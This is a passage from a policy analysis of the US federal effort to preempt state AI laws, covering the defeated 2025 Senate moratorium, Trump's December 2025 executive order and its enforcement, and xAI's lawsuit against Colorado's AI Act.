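Supporters relied mostly on the patchwork argument and the worry that states were regulating too early. The a16z-backed American Innovators Network said that complying with the various state rules had become "a complete barrier to entry for startups". The Senate Commerce Committee's *Conservatives, Little Tech, and Business Leaders Voice Support* includes its statement and others from the US Chamber of Commerce, manufacturers and retailers. Many supporters also said the patchwork would help China. Others made the constitutional argument that AI services fall under Congress's authority because they cross state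 borders.

Supporters of the moratorium argued that a pause would not leave people unprotected, because laws on fraud, civil rights, defective products and consumer protection would still apply to AI. Will Rinehart of the American Enterprise Institute called the moratorium a compromise that put "getting regulation right over getting it fast". Senator Todd Young of Indiana, who had worked on AI standards, hoped it would force Congress to write national rules.

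This argument is stronger for laws that regulate ordinary uses of AI, where general laws already cover much of the harm, than for laws on frontier models. A consumer protection law may help someone cheated by a chatbot, but it doesn't require a developer to test whether a model can help build a weapon. Some supporters also described the proposal as milder than it was. Thierer wrote in May 2025 about a pause on "NEW state regulatory enactments", but the House text also barred states from enforcing AI laws they had already passed. The retailers' federation described the moratorium more accurately, praising it for covering both future and existing laws.

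The two sides disagreed most about how a pause would affect Congress. Young and Obernolte expected a deadline to produce a federal law. Opponents thought a pause would make one less likely, because companies that no longer had to worry about state laws would have little reason to accept federal rules. The internet tax moratorium, the supporters' favorite precedent, gives the opponents' view some support. Congress passed it as a temporary measure in 1998 and made it permanent in 2016. The comparison is imperfect, because a permanent ban on a tax can be good policy, whereas supporters of the AI moratorium said they eventually wanted regulation.

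Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, accepted part of the patchwork argument but opposed the moratorium. In a *New York Times* essay, he called it "far too blunt an instrument" and warned that without a federal plan, it would leave the country with neither state action nor a national policy.

### The opposition, and what the safety groups did

The opposition was large and unusually Republican. Inside Privacy's *Senate Nixes State AI Enforcement Moratorium for Now* counts 40 state attorneys general, 17 Republican governors and state legislators from all 50 states among the opponents. Governor Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas, once Trump's press secretary, led the governors. Tech Oversight's *Conservative Opposition to AI Moratorium Emerges, CA Advances Chatbot Bill* reported that 260 legislators had signed one open letter and that the House Freedom Caucus, a group of very conservative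 members, had asked Senate Republicans to remove the moratorium.

Much of this opposition came from people who had passed laws of their own. In Cruz's home state of Texas, for example, Governor Greg Abbott had just signed a broad AI law that would probably have endangered the state's share of the money, according to The Texas Tribune (2025). The consumer group Public Citizen estimated that the moratorium would override more than 200 state laws.

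Child-safety groups and artists had the most sympathetic cases against the moratorium. Megan Garcia, a Florida mother who has sued a chatbot company over her 14-year-old son's suicide, joined other bereaved parents in writing to lawmakers that the moratorium would give companies "a license to develop and market dangerous products with impunity". Tennessee's musicians had won the ELVIS Act, which bars the use of AI to copy an artist's voice without consent. Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee first criticized the moratorium because it threatened that law, according to *US House Passes 10-Year Moratorium on State AI Laws* (Hendrix and Lima-Strong, 2025). The Writers Guild of America East and the West Coast dockworkers' union also opposed the moratorium.

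AI safety groups worked within this coalition but did not lead it publicly. Encode, formerly Encode Justice and a sponsor of SB 1047, sent a letter that a Democrat read out at the House committee's meeting in May. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a nonprofit that favors stronger AI rules, compared the House and Senate texts for readers on Capitol Hill and hosted the state legislators' letter on its website. Its president, Brad Carson, noted that Congress had failed for a decade to regulate social media. The Future of Life Institute lobbied senators with help from Van Beek, who had worked for the Senate majority leader, John Thune. Bullock's think tank, LawAI, published analyses of each new draft, sometimes within hours.

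The safety groups had not expected this fight so soon. Van Beek told Obsolete that he and others were "caught off guard" because they had assumed the Byrd rule would stop the moratorium.

They also said very little in public about catastrophic risk. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, who worries mainly about such risks, complained in *AI Moratorium Stripped From BBB* that hardly anybody had mentioned them and that the winning arguments were about children, copyright and Big Tech. This slightly overstates the case, since Greene had objected to "the development of skynet and the rise of the machines", though her main complaint was about states' rights. Mowshowitz thought the silence made sense for people trying to defeat a bill, who can welcome any objection that wins a vote. Such a coalition would be much less useful for passing a frontier safety law, because its members agreed only on opposing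 the moratorium.

### The five-year compromise and its collapse

By the last weekend of June, the Republican opponents included Blackburn, Josh Hawley of Missouri, Rand Paul of Kentucky and Ron Johnson of Wisconsin. Four Republicans and every Democrat would be enough to remove the moratorium, so Cruz negotiated with Blackburn. On Sunday, June 29, they announced a compromise that cut the pause to five years and exempted some state laws, including those on child sexual abuse material, children's online safety and the use of a person's name, voice or likeness.

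The exemption protected these laws only if they did not impose an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI systems. That evening, *The AI Moratorium* (Arnold and Bullock, 2025) explained why this condition could defeat the exemption's purpose. The ELVIS Act is mostly about AI, so nearly all of its burden falls on AI companies, and a court could easily call that disproportionate. The laws Blackburn wanted to protect would probably have lost their protection because they dealt with AI directly.

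The R Street Institute disagreed. *The Blackburn-Cruz AI Regulatory Pause Compromise Offers a Path Forward* argued that the text only added a few examples to an existing exemption for general laws. A court might have accepted that argument, but the phrase gave a new defense to every company that a state accused of breaking such a law, so Blackburn would have been relying on judges to protect Tennessee's statute. The earlier draft did not contain the phrase, so on this point the compromise was arguably worse for the states.

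On Monday, a coalition of more than 130 organizations made the same objection. So did Americans for Responsible Innovation, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *What Others Are Saying About the Blackburn-Cruz AI Moratorium Amendment*, a page from Cantwell's side. Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group whose support the deal needed, said the senators had written it without its input. IAPP's *Competing Republican visions for tech policy in the 118th Congress* says the coalition's letter appears to have changed Blackburn's mind, and that she abandoned the deal when Cruz would not delete the phrase.

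In *The unholy alliance that killed the AI moratorium*, Nguyen gives most of the credit to two Trump allies. Mike Davis, a conservative lawyer, called the podcaster Steve Bannon at 8 a.m. on Monday and told him the compromise was worse than the original. Bannon attacked "AI amnesty" for much of that day's broadcast. Davis says 3,000 listeners contacted their senators 9,000 times. Bannon also told Blackburn privately that his audience would support her if she backed out. Blackburn's office denies that Bannon persuaded her.

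The two accounts are compatible. The coalition's letter gave Blackburn a specific defect to object to, and Bannon's audience made it safer for a Republican to object. Van Beek told Nguyen that events had gone basically as Bannon and Davis described. His agreement is some evidence for their account, because the Future of Life Institute had lobbied on the issue and could have claimed more of the credit.

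Blackburn announced at about 8 p.m. that the provision was unacceptable. An hour later she filed an amendment to remove it, with Cantwell as cosponsor. Nguyen's count at that point was 50–50, with Blackburn, Hawley and Paul joining the Democrats. The count leaves out Johnson, who had also been opposed. Susan Collins of Maine then signed on, giving the amendment a majority.

Only Trump was likely to reverse this. Cruz said Trump had privately called the compromise "a terrific agreement," and both Lutnick and David Sacks, the president's AI adviser, supported a moratorium. Davis had been texting Trump and calling the White House to ask that the president stay out of it. Lobbyists expected a presidential statement at 1 a.m., but none came. Axios' *What the AI pause collapse signals for tech policy* (2025) noted that Trump never took a specific public position on the ban.

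The Senate voted shortly after 4 a.m. on July 1. Cruz withdrew the compromise and blamed its failure on "outside interests", naming China, Governor Newsom and a teachers' union leader among those who hated the moratorium. *Senate pulls AI regulatory ban from GOP bill after complaints from states* (Brown and O'Brien, 2025) reports that he did not mention the Republican governors and attorneys general who had opposed it. The amendment to remove the moratorium passed 99–1, with Cruz voting for it. Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican, cast the only vote against it.

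### What the 99–1 vote measures

The senators' earlier positions don't support the way opponents of preemption have often cited the 99–1 vote, as if nearly every senator had rejected the idea. Associated Press' *How a GOP rift over tech regulation doomed a ban* reported that the leadership of both chambers had at first backed the moratorium. On Monday morning, less than a day before the vote, there seemed to be enough Republican votes to keep the five-year version.

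| Republican senator | Position before the vote | Vote |
|---|---|---|
| Ted Cruz | Wrote the Senate version | To remove |
| Todd Young | Apparently favored a pause until the end of Trump's term | To remove |
| Bernie Moreno | Wanted the federal government to set the rules for interstate commerce | To remove |
| Kevin Cramer, Rick Scott | Had expressed concerns | To remove |
| Marsha Blackburn | Opposed it, accepted five years, then opposed it again | To remove |
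| Josh Hawley, Rand Paul, Ron Johnson | Opposed | To remove |
| Susan Collins | Joined Blackburn's amendment on Monday night | To remove |
| Thom Tillis | Opposed the whole budget bill | To keep |

Moreno's view, which Jackson (2025) reports in *‘Big Beautiful’ Bill Blocking US State-Based AI Regulations Passes House*, concerns federal authority and is not an explicit promise to vote for the moratorium. Tillis had just announced his retirement and, according to Mowshowitz, was voting against every amendment on principle, so his vote was not a defense of the moratorium.

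Probably only a narrow majority of senators really opposed the moratorium. All 47 senators on the Democratic side apparently did, and the five Republicans who had clearly come out against it by Monday night bring the total to 52. Cramer and Scott might have made it 54. The other 45 or so Republicans who voted for the amendment had not publicly opposed the moratorium beforehand, as far as the reporting shows, and some had supported it.

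Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a libertarian group that supported the moratorium, said the 99–1 vote was not a real vote and that Republicans had agreed to vote together to save face once they knew they would lose. Chilson had an obvious reason to play down the defeat, but Mowshowitz, who welcomed the result, believed him. The Center for American Progress, which also opposed the moratorium, attributed the margin to how Cruz had drafted the text to fit reconciliation, not to near-universal opposition to preemption.

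Cruz's conduct on the floor supports Chilson. Axios' *Senate strips AI moratorium* (2025) reports that he suggested accepting the amendment to remove the moratorium by voice vote, which would have left no record of who supported it. Blackburn asked for a recorded vote. Opponents of the moratorium had worried that Thune would quietly restore it in a final package of amendments, and a record of 99 votes made that much harder. If Blackburn had accepted the voice vote, the moratorium would still have lost, but there would be no 99–1 count.

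The tally does show how unattractive the moratorium had become. Senators often vote for a losing measure to get credit with donors or activists, but no supporter of the moratorium did so. Supporters evidently thought that a recorded vote for it would hurt them more with conservative voters than it would help them with the technology industry. Thierer gave a similar explanation, telling the Associated Press that Republican animosity toward Big Tech was "the differentiating factor". Guthrie blamed the loss on the leaders' failure to explain the idea to enough of their colleagues.

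The moratorium's narrow loss in July 2025 gave its supporters good reason to try again. Guthrie said the idea was not going away, and that the question was whether to combine it with federal AI rules. Safety groups also expected another attempt. Axios' *New push for national AI rules likely after state ban fails* (2025) reported two days after the vote that Chris MacKenzie of Americans for Responsible Innovation did not think the battle was over, and that advocates expected a separate bill to override state AI laws.

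## The defense bill attempt and the December 2025 executive order

Three weeks after the Senate removed the moratorium, the Trump administration proposed using federal funding to discourage state AI laws without waiting for Congress. Its AI Action Plan of July 23, 2025 recommended that AI-related federal funding not go to "states with burdensome AI regulations that waste these funds", according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump AI Action Plan Proposes Defunding States With Regulations* (2025). The plan also said the federal government should not interfere with "prudent laws that are not unduly restrictive to innovation", which Construction Dive also quoted. These passages did not specify which laws counted as burdensome or prudent.

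The law firm Baker Botts read the plan as telling agencies to consider a state's regulatory climate when they hand out AI-related money. StateScoop's *Defeated state AI moratorium finds new life in Trump’s AI Action Plan* presented this as a revival of the defeated moratorium, but the two are only partly alike. Senator Cruz's proposed statute had offered states new money in return for a fixed promise. The plan left the decision to each agency, so state legislators could not know which bills would put which grants at risk.

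### The defense bill

On November 17, House Majority Leader Steve Scalise said Republican leaders were considering another attempt at preemption, this time by adding it to the annual defense bill. President Trump endorsed the idea on social media the next day, calling for one federal standard in either the defense bill or a separate bill. Supporters of the July moratorium had hoped for a similar public statement from him but never got one.

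The Byrd rule did not apply to the defense bill, but the bill needed 60 votes in the Senate, including at least seven from the Democratic side, which had apparently opposed the moratorium unanimously. Democrats would have wanted something in return, probably federal safety rules or protections for children, and House leaders had not published a text to negotiate over.

Much the same people resisted the measure as in the summer. Thirty-six state attorneys general from both parties wrote to Congress on November 25, and the letter from nearly 300 state lawmakers was part of the same campaign. Among Republicans, Governor DeSantis, Senator Hawley and Representative Greene objected publicly. On December 2 Scalise conceded that the defense bill was not the best place for the measure and said leaders would look for another. Negotiators left it out of the text they released a few days later. Neither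 chamber voted on the measure, so its support can't be compared directly with the 99–1 vote.

### Whether the order was a substitute for Congress

A draft of the executive order leaked while the defense bill was still under negotiation.

| Date in 2025 | Defense bill | Executive order |
|---|---|---|
| November 17–18 | Scalise raises preemption and Trump endorses it | |
| November 19 | Talks continue | The draft order leaks |
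| November 21 | Talks continue | Press reports say the White House has paused the order |
| December 2 | Scalise says preemption will not go in | |
| December 7–8 | Negotiators release the text without it | Trump announces an order |
| December 11 | | Trump signs |

The administration had evidently drafted the order before the attempt in Congress failed. The draft already contained the condition on broadband grants in nearly its final wording, and the idea of withholding money went back to July. The administration therefore prepared the order in parallel with the effort in Congress, but seems to have used it as a fallback, because Trump signed it only after the defense bill attempt failed. The reported pause fits this reading, though the White House may also have paused for other reasons, such as Republican anger at the draft.

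The order could not fully substitute for legislation, and its drafters seem to have known that. The White House's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) presents the measures as a check on the "most onerous and excessive" state laws until a national standard exists, and asks the president's advisers to draft one for Congress.

### The Task Force and the Commerce Department's list

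Trump gave the attorney general 30 days to create the AI Litigation Task Force, whose "sole responsibility" is to challenge state AI laws that are inconsistent with federal policy. That policy, stated in a single sentence, is to sustain American dominance in AI through a "minimally burdensome" national framework. The order names two possible grounds for the lawsuits, that a state law unconstitutionally regulates interstate commerce or that existing federal regulations preempt it. It also allows challenges to state laws that the attorney general judges unlawful for any other reason.

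Critics find both suggested grounds weak. The commerce argument has the problems that Bullock identified, and very few federal AI regulations could displace a state law. The administration's best reply is the catch-all, which, as Bullock's think tank, the Institute for Law & AI, noted, lets the Task Force use any legal basis the Justice Department comes up with. The Task Force only has to find a good argument against one state AI law, not show that such laws are invalid in general. By December 2026 the department had gone to court over Colorado's AI Act but had no ruling in its favor.

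Trump also gave the Commerce Department 90 days, until March 11, 2026, to publish a review identifying "onerous" state AI laws. At a minimum, the review had to identify laws that require AI models to "alter their truthful outputs" and laws that may force companies to disclose information in violation of the Constitution. The second category is the one that matters for frontier developers, because SB 53, the RAISE Act and the Illinois law consist mostly of requirements to publish and report. A Commerce Department that took a broad view of the First Amendment could list all three.

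The order cites as its authority a statute on the department's communications and information functions. That is probably enough, since an agency hardly needs permission to publish its opinion of a state law. The objection is to the consequences, because "onerous" is not a legal category and a state on the list could lose grants without any court having found fault with its law. Defenders can say that a state could still sue when an agency withheld money.

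Two House Republicans, Gabe Evans of Colorado and Nick Langworthy of New York, wrote to the department urging it to include specific state laws on the list. Evans's office published the letter.

The Commerce Department missed the deadline. Axios' *Trump's missed AI deadlines* (2026) found in late April that it had neither published the review nor explained the delay. At the end of November, Broadband Breakfast named the order, a legislative framework and a proposed agency statement as the year's main federal attempts to override state laws, but not a Commerce list.

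This delay held up much of the rest of the order. The broadband condition applies to states whose laws are on the list, and the deadline for the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) starts only when the list appears. The Task Force depends less on the list because the order lets it sue over laws that Commerce has not listed, although Baker Botts described a sequence in which Commerce identifies laws and then refers them for litigation. The Justice Department acted on Colorado without waiting for a list.

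### The broadband money

The order's largest financial threat concerns the same BEAD broadband program that Cruz had used. The administration had told states to choose the cheapest technology instead of favoring fiber-optic cable, which left about $21 billion of the $42.45 billion unspent. States hoped to spend this "non-deployment" money on other things. Roll Call's *NTIA opens door to new federal broadband grants* (2026) mentions digital literacy, affordable devices and precision agriculture. Trump directed Commerce to make any state with a listed law ineligible for the non-deployment money, "to the maximum extent allowed by Federal law".

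Representative Doris Matsui, a California Democrat, gave the main objection at a House hearing in June 2026. Congress passed the broadband program to connect people, she said, and "did not condition broadband funding on whether a state regulates AI". Her argument is stronger because senators had removed a proposal to tie broadband money to AI laws in July 2025. When the Supreme Court ruled against Truman's seizure of the steel mills, several justices counted it against him that Congress had earlier declined to give presidents that power. Courts are wary of reading much into a proposal's failure, but the broadband proposal was unusually close to what the president later ordered.

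The order itself contains part of the administration's reply. It cites the section of the broadband statute that governs leftover funds, and it requires Commerce to explain how a fragmented set of AI laws undermines broadband projects and the applications that rely on them. If AI laws did hinder the program, a condition about them would look like ordinary grant management. Arielle Roth, who runs the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), the Commerce agency in charge of the program, made a version of this argument to Matsui when she called the relationship between broadband and AI "symbiotic". The argument is a stretch, because a law requiring OpenAI to publish a safety framework has no obvious effect on whether a farmhouse in Nebraska gets a broadband connection.

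NTIA has repeatedly put off the decision:

- On March 6, 2026, five days before its deadline, it delayed the guidance to review comments and hear again from state broadband officials, according to Broadband Breakfast's *NTIA Needs More Time to Issue Guidance on Non-Deployment Funding* (2026).
- On June 30 Roth told the House hearing that there was "no final decision" on the AI condition, and promised guidance on the leftover money that summer (Roll Call's *Billions in rural broadband funds still on hold* (2026)).
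- On September 3 the agency directed part of the money to homes and businesses that the first round had missed, and left other uses to later guidance.

The later guidance may be a long way off because the agency first wants to know what the new round will cost. Broadband Breakfast's *More Non-Deployment Guidance Not Coming Soon, NTIA Says* (2026) lists up to 97 days for settling which locations qualify, 90 for bidding and another 90 for federal review. If each step took the maximum, the process would run into June 2027. The new round will also leave less money to withhold. One outside estimate put its cost at $5.6 billion to $9.3 billion, which would leave roughly $12 billion to $15 billion, although NTIA's tentative count of locations was less than half the number used in that estimate.

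States were still waiting at the end of September, when senators pressed the agency again (Keith, 2026, *Senators Press NTIA on BEAD Non-Deployment Funds*). In March, Republican senators Deb Fischer of Nebraska, Jerry Moran of Kansas and Susan Collins of Maine had asked for another round of deployment, and Fischer also wanted to free money for precision agriculture. If the administration withheld these funds over AI laws, it would probably upset some senators in its own party.

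The threat has had little effect on frontier laws so far. California accepted its main broadband award in November 2026 with SB 53 in force, though the award does not test the AI condition because it was for building networks and the order threatens only the leftover funds. Neenan (2026), in *California Accepts BEAD Funding, But Disputes Trump White House Conditions*, reported that the state disputed conditions affecting its rules on net neutrality and on phone companies' duty to serve every customer.

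Trump's order also went beyond broadband, telling every agency to decide whether it could attach a similar condition to its discretionary grants. A state without a conflicting AI law would have to refrain from enacting one, and a state that had one would sign a binding agreement not to enforce it while the grant lasted. This is close to Cruz's bargain, applied across the whole government, and it faces the same objection that Congress controls the conditions on federal money. A possible reply is that some grant statutes give agencies wide discretion. As of mid-June, the White House had not indicated that it had withheld money from any state over an AI law, according to ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026).

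### The FCC and a federal disclosure standard

Trump asked the chairman of the FCC, which regulates telephone, broadcasting and cable companies, to open a proceeding on a federal reporting and disclosure standard for AI models that would preempt conflicting state laws. In theory this is the most dangerous provision for the frontier laws, because reporting and disclosure are most of what they require. If the commission adopted a valid standard that was weaker than SB 53 and barred states from requiring more, it could override state laws even though Congress had refused to pass a statute doing so.

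An FCC standard might not be valid. The order cites a statute for the Commerce review, the broadband condition and the FTC's statement, but none for the FCC. Congress gave the commission power over communications by wire and radio, which does not obviously cover a company that trains a model. The commission could argue that people use AI over the networks it regulates, but that argument would let it regulate nearly everything online. Courts no longer defer to agencies' readings of their statutes and would be unlikely to accept it. The order asks only for a proceeding to determine *whether* to adopt a standard, which suggests that its drafters saw the problem. The FCC's 90-day period for starting that proceeding has not begun, because Commerce has not produced its list.

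### The FTC's theory of deception

Trump told the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) to explain when the federal ban on unfair and deceptive practices, in Section 5 of the FTC Act, preempts state laws that require changes to the "truthful outputs" of AI models. On July 1, 2026, almost four months late, the FTC's two commissioners voted unanimously to seek comment on a draft *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026).

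The argument is that AI companies have led people to believe that their systems try to give accurate answers, so a company that secretly steers its system toward some other goal, such as correcting historical injustices, deceives its customers. Honest errors caused by the limits of the technology do not count as deception. If a state law forces a company to steer its system in this way, the company cannot obey the state without breaking federal law. According to the draft, as quoted by the law firm Spencer Fane, "State law that requires an AI firm to deceive its consumers obviously conflicts" with Section 5, and federal law prevails.

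Colorado is the main example. Sequeira (2026), in *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology*, noted that the state had already repealed the law at the center of the dispute, but the FTC's draft also covers the replacement. Arnold & Porter's *FTC’s Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026) explains that the commission sees a similar problem in the new law, because developers may still be liable when their customers use AI in a discriminatory way.

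Suppose a company sells software that ranks job applicants and, to avoid liability in Colorado, adjusts the rankings so they don't unfairly disadvantage older applicants. If it doesn't tell employers, the FTC might say it has deceived them. Under the draft, truthful and prominent disclosure avoids liability, and Colorado does not forbid disclosure, so the company can obey both laws by telling employers about the adjustment. In March, before the draft came out, the technology policy think tank TechFreedom (2026) made the more general point that Section 5 by its terms preempts no state law, and that courts have long upheld state consumer laws unless state and federal law "cannot stand in the same" area.

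Arnold & Porter suggests that the FTC could fall back on obstacle preemption, arguing that laws like Colorado's make hidden steering more likely because they push developers into adjustments that are hard to disclose fully. A sentence buried in the terms of service would not be enough disclosure in the FTC's view, and a company that keeps advertising the best possible answers might undo its own disclosure. This argument is better than claiming a direct conflict, but a judge would have to find that a general ban on deception was meant to displace anti-discrimination laws. The commission also faces a First Amendment objection that penalizing "ideological" steering punishes companies for their editorial choices. It would probably reply that it is only policing misleading commercial claims.

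Comments closed on July 31, and at the end of November Broadband Breakfast still described the statement as proposed. Even a final version would mostly affect companies, by warning them that obeying a state law is no defense to a federal charge of deception. It would have little effect on the frontier laws, because none of the three requires a developer to change a model's answers to factual questions, and a user who is refused help with a nerve agent would have little basis for claiming to be deceived.

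### The request for legislation and its exemptions

The part of the order that is hardest to challenge calls for two White House advisers to write a legislative recommendation. The Constitution expressly lets presidents recommend measures to Congress, so the only real objection is to the recommendation's content. The administration published the recommendation, a four-page framework, on March 20, 2026.

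The order barred the recommendation from proposing to preempt otherwise lawful state laws on child safety, data centers and other computing infrastructure, or a state's own purchase and use of AI, and it left room for further exemptions. The draft leaked in November had no such list. The groups that had helped defeat the moratorium probably helped influence the addition of child safety.

These exemptions limit what the advisers could propose to Congress, but nothing in the order stops the Task Force from suing over a child-safety law or Commerce from listing one. The White House said it would not target state laws that protect children and consumers or prevent fraud, according to ABC News, but this is a political promise that a state could not enforce in court.

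| Provision | Statute cited in the order | Result by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI Litigation Task Force | None | Created; the department has gone to court over Colorado's law |
| Commerce review of state laws | Communications functions of the Commerce Department | Missed its March deadline; no list among the federal actions reported by late November |
| Broadband condition | Broadband program's rules on leftover funds | No decision announced by September |
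| Conditions on other grants | None | No sign by June of money withheld |
| FCC disclosure standard | None | Waiting for the Commerce list |
| FTC policy statement | FTC Act, Section 5 | Proposed in July |
| Recommendation to Congress | None needed | Published in March |

### Whether states changed their bills

State legislatures kept passing AI laws. Babwah Brennen (2026), in *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026*, counted 109 new state AI laws by July 1, compared with 121 by the same date a year earlier. The number of states passing them fell more sharply, from 39 to 29, although ten of the states without a new law were still in session.

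The threat to broadband money does not explain much of the drop. If it did, the states that held back should have been those with the most to lose. States without a new AI law did have more broadband funding on average ($921 million) than states with one ($742 million), but only because California was counted among the states without one. Newsom signed AI bills in September, and with California moved to the other group, the average is about $780 million for states without a new law and $874 million for states with one. Party control does not explain much either, since 61% of states under full Republican control had passed AI laws, compared with 69% of those under full Democratic control.

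The new laws changed more in subject than in number. Fourteen states, eight of them under full Republican control, passed laws on companion chatbots, and states passed 28 laws on data centers. The order had exempted child safety and data centers from the proposed preemption, and Babwah Brennen thinks this may have steered legislators toward them. Both topics were popular anyway, so the order may explain little of the change.

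Direct pressure probably mattered more than the formal provisions. A president can call allied legislators without statutory authority, and nobody can challenge the call in court. Axios reported in April, without naming the bills, that the White House was calling legislators in Republican states to alter AI bills it disliked. In the clearest case, the White House told Utah's Senate leaders in writing in February 2026 that it opposed a transparency bill by Doug Fiefia, a Republican, and the bill did not pass. Many bills fail in a short session without White House opposition, but Utah's legislature is firmly Republican and the bill resembled SB 53, so the intervention is a plausible explanation.

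Colorado also changed its law. In May 2026 Governor Polis signed a replacement that relies mostly on notices to consumers, after xAI and the Justice Department had both gone to court over the original. The original was the only specific state law criticized in Trump's order, which called it "a new Colorado law banning 'algorithmic discrimination'". Federal pressure may have sped up the rewrite, but the wish for one came earlier. Polis had been unhappy with the law since signing it in 2024, and the legislature had already postponed it once before the order was issued.

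The order had no visible effect on the frontier laws in Democratic states. Mary Edly-Allen, the Senate sponsor in Illinois, told the Associated Press that "we're pretty independent" when asked about Trump's threat. Connecticut took only the whistleblower protections from the California model and left out safety frameworks and incident reports, but no public evidence connects that choice to the order.

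### Federal action against the developers

Babwah Brennen noted in July 2026 that the administration had recently restricted or delayed the release of some of the most advanced models on national security grounds, while still opposing state laws on those same models. Neither SB 53 nor its two successors lets a state hold back a release. On this point the White House had gone further than the legislatures it was criticizing, and no statute set out when it would do so.

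The FTC also investigated developers. In mid-October it confirmed that it had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic over possible consumer protection violations, as part of an inquiry it began that summer, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). It reportedly wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later that month it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, and people at other AI companies received similar demands, according to Axios' *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026).

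The commission relied on the same ban on unfair and deceptive practices that it had cited against Colorado in July. The ban suits this purpose much better, because a company that advertises safeguards it does not maintain is deceiving people in the ordinary sense. California's attorney general makes a similar allegation against OpenAI under state law.

Subpoenas only demand information, and the commission may have motives other than reducing catastrophic risk, but the inquiry could still have large consequences. The FTC often settles deception cases with orders that govern a company's conduct for 20 years. Such an order could require outside assessments of a developer's safeguards, a requirement that California and New York dropped from their own bills. Anthropic said the inquiry could bring significant costs and changes to how it designs its models.

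## Lawsuits over state AI laws and against AI developers

xAI, the Elon Musk company that makes the chatbot Grok and is now part of SpaceX, has sued California, Colorado and Minnesota over their AI laws since late 2025. The Justice Department filed papers supporting xAI in the Colorado and Minnesota cases. Colorado's law dealt with discrimination in decisions such as hiring and lending, and Minnesota's bans tools that make fake nude images. Neither law concerns catastrophic risk. The cases matter for the frontier laws mainly because a ruling on free speech or interstate commerce could be used against other state AI laws.

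### xAI's suit against Colorado

Colorado's 2024 law, SB 24-205, covered "high-risk" AI systems, those that play a substantial part in decisions about jobs, loans, housing, health care and similar matters. Developers had to take reasonable care to protect people from "algorithmic discrimination". They also had to disclose the risks to their business customers, the public and the state attorney general. Each violation could cost $20,000.

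xAI sued the attorney general, Phil Weiser, on April 9, 2026, less than three months before the law was due to take effect. xAI's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026) makes six claims, most of them about free speech, interstate commerce and vagueness. The last is that the law violates the Equal Protection Clause, which forbids states to treat people differently by race without a very strong justification.

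The Justice Department moved to join the case on April 24, the first time the federal government had tried to invalidate a state AI law under Trump's order, according to Squire Patton Boggs' *The Colorado AI Act Hits a Wall* (2026). The Justice Department (2026) objected on equal protection grounds that the law required companies to prevent unintentional differences in how their products affected racial groups or the sexes. The department also objected to the law's exemption for systems used only to widen a pool of applicants or customers in order to "increase diversity or redress historical discrimination".

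Suppose a bank uses a model that never sees an applicant's race but approves fewer Black applicants than white ones with similar finances. If that difference was unlawful, the developer would have had to take reasonable care to prevent it. According to Addicting Info's *Who gets to regulate AI?*, the department argues that a company can do this only by taking race into account, so the state would be ordering it to treat people differently by race. But a company that favored some groups to increase diversity would be exempt.

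The first objection would apply far beyond Colorado, because federal employment law has long prohibited some unintentional discrimination of this kind. xAI itself cites federal civil rights statutes as a reason Colorado's law was unnecessary. A developer can also sometimes reduce a disparity without classifying anyone, for example by dropping ZIP codes from the data. The exemption was harder to defend, because the Supreme Court had ruled against race-conscious university admissions in 2023. Colorado could have replied that it was only declining to punish such programs, and a court might have struck down the exemption and kept the rest of the law.

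Trump's order had not suggested equal protection as a ground for lawsuits, but the department may have preferred it because xAI had already filed an equal protection case that the department could join. The Civil Rights Act of 1964 lets the attorney general join such a private case if it concerns race or sex and is of general public importance. McDermott's *Colorado AI bill signed after predecessor's enforcement blocked* reports that the department also objected to compelled speech and burdensome compliance in its complaint, but the department mentioned neither in its public announcement.

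### Why Colorado replaced the law

Governor Polis signed SB 26-189, which replaced the 2024 law, five weeks after xAI sued. State officials had been trying to change the 2024 law for two years, so the timing alone does not show that the lawsuit led to its replacement.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| May 2024 | Polis signs the law but expresses "reservations" |
| June 2024 | Polis, Weiser and the bill's sponsor say they want to revise it |
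| May 2025 | Polis, Weiser and four other prominent Democrats ask legislators to delay it until January 2027 |
| August 2025 | Weiser calls the law "really problematic"; a special session delays it to June 30, 2026 |
| December 11, 2025 | Trump's order criticizes the law |
| April 9, 2026 | xAI sues; no legislator has yet introduced an amending bill that session |
| April 24 | The Justice Department moves to join the case |
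| April 27 | A magistrate judge suspends enforcement, with Colorado's agreement |
| May 14 | Polis signs the replacement |

Most of the early events in this table come from the complaint, because xAI quoted Colorado officials to show that the law was flawed. These officials had criticized the law before xAI sued, so it is hard to credit the lawsuit with the repeal. LexBlog attributes the changes mainly to business pressure and a working group set up by the governor, but thinks the lawsuit and the federal position affected the speed of the final push. Squire Patton Boggs also gives federal pressure part of the credit.

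Legislators had reasons besides the lawsuit to hurry, since their session ended in the second week of May and the law was due to take effect on June 30. They passed a new law even though the suspension of April 27 had removed some of the urgency, because it would have protected companies if the legislature had done nothing. But legislators had also faced deadlines in 2025 and had only postponed the law. At most, the lawsuit probably led Colorado to rewrite the law in May instead of delaying it again.

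The new law is much narrower. It drops the duty of reasonable care, along with mandatory risk-management programs and impact assessments, according to Davis Polk's *Colorado repeals and replaces landmark AI Act*. Companies must tell people when an automated system helps make an important decision about them. If the decision is unfavorable, the company has 30 days to explain the system's role. People can correct inaccurate data and ask for a human to review the decision where that is commercially reasonable. Developers must give their business customers documentation on a system's uses and limits. Only the attorney general can enforce the law, and through 2029 companies get a chance to fix a violation before facing a penalty, Addicting Info reports.

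### What remains in court

xAI's lawsuit continued after Colorado replaced the 2024 law it challenged. Weiser agreed not to enforce that law or any replacement until the court rules on a request for a preliminary injunction (an order blocking a law while a case continues), according to Chambers' *Artificial Intelligence 2026* (2026). xAI has until 28 days after Weiser's office adopts final rules under the new law to make that request. Companies cannot be penalized for anything they do up to 14 days after the court's decision, according to Bloomberg Law's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk's xAI Seeks Injunction* (2026).

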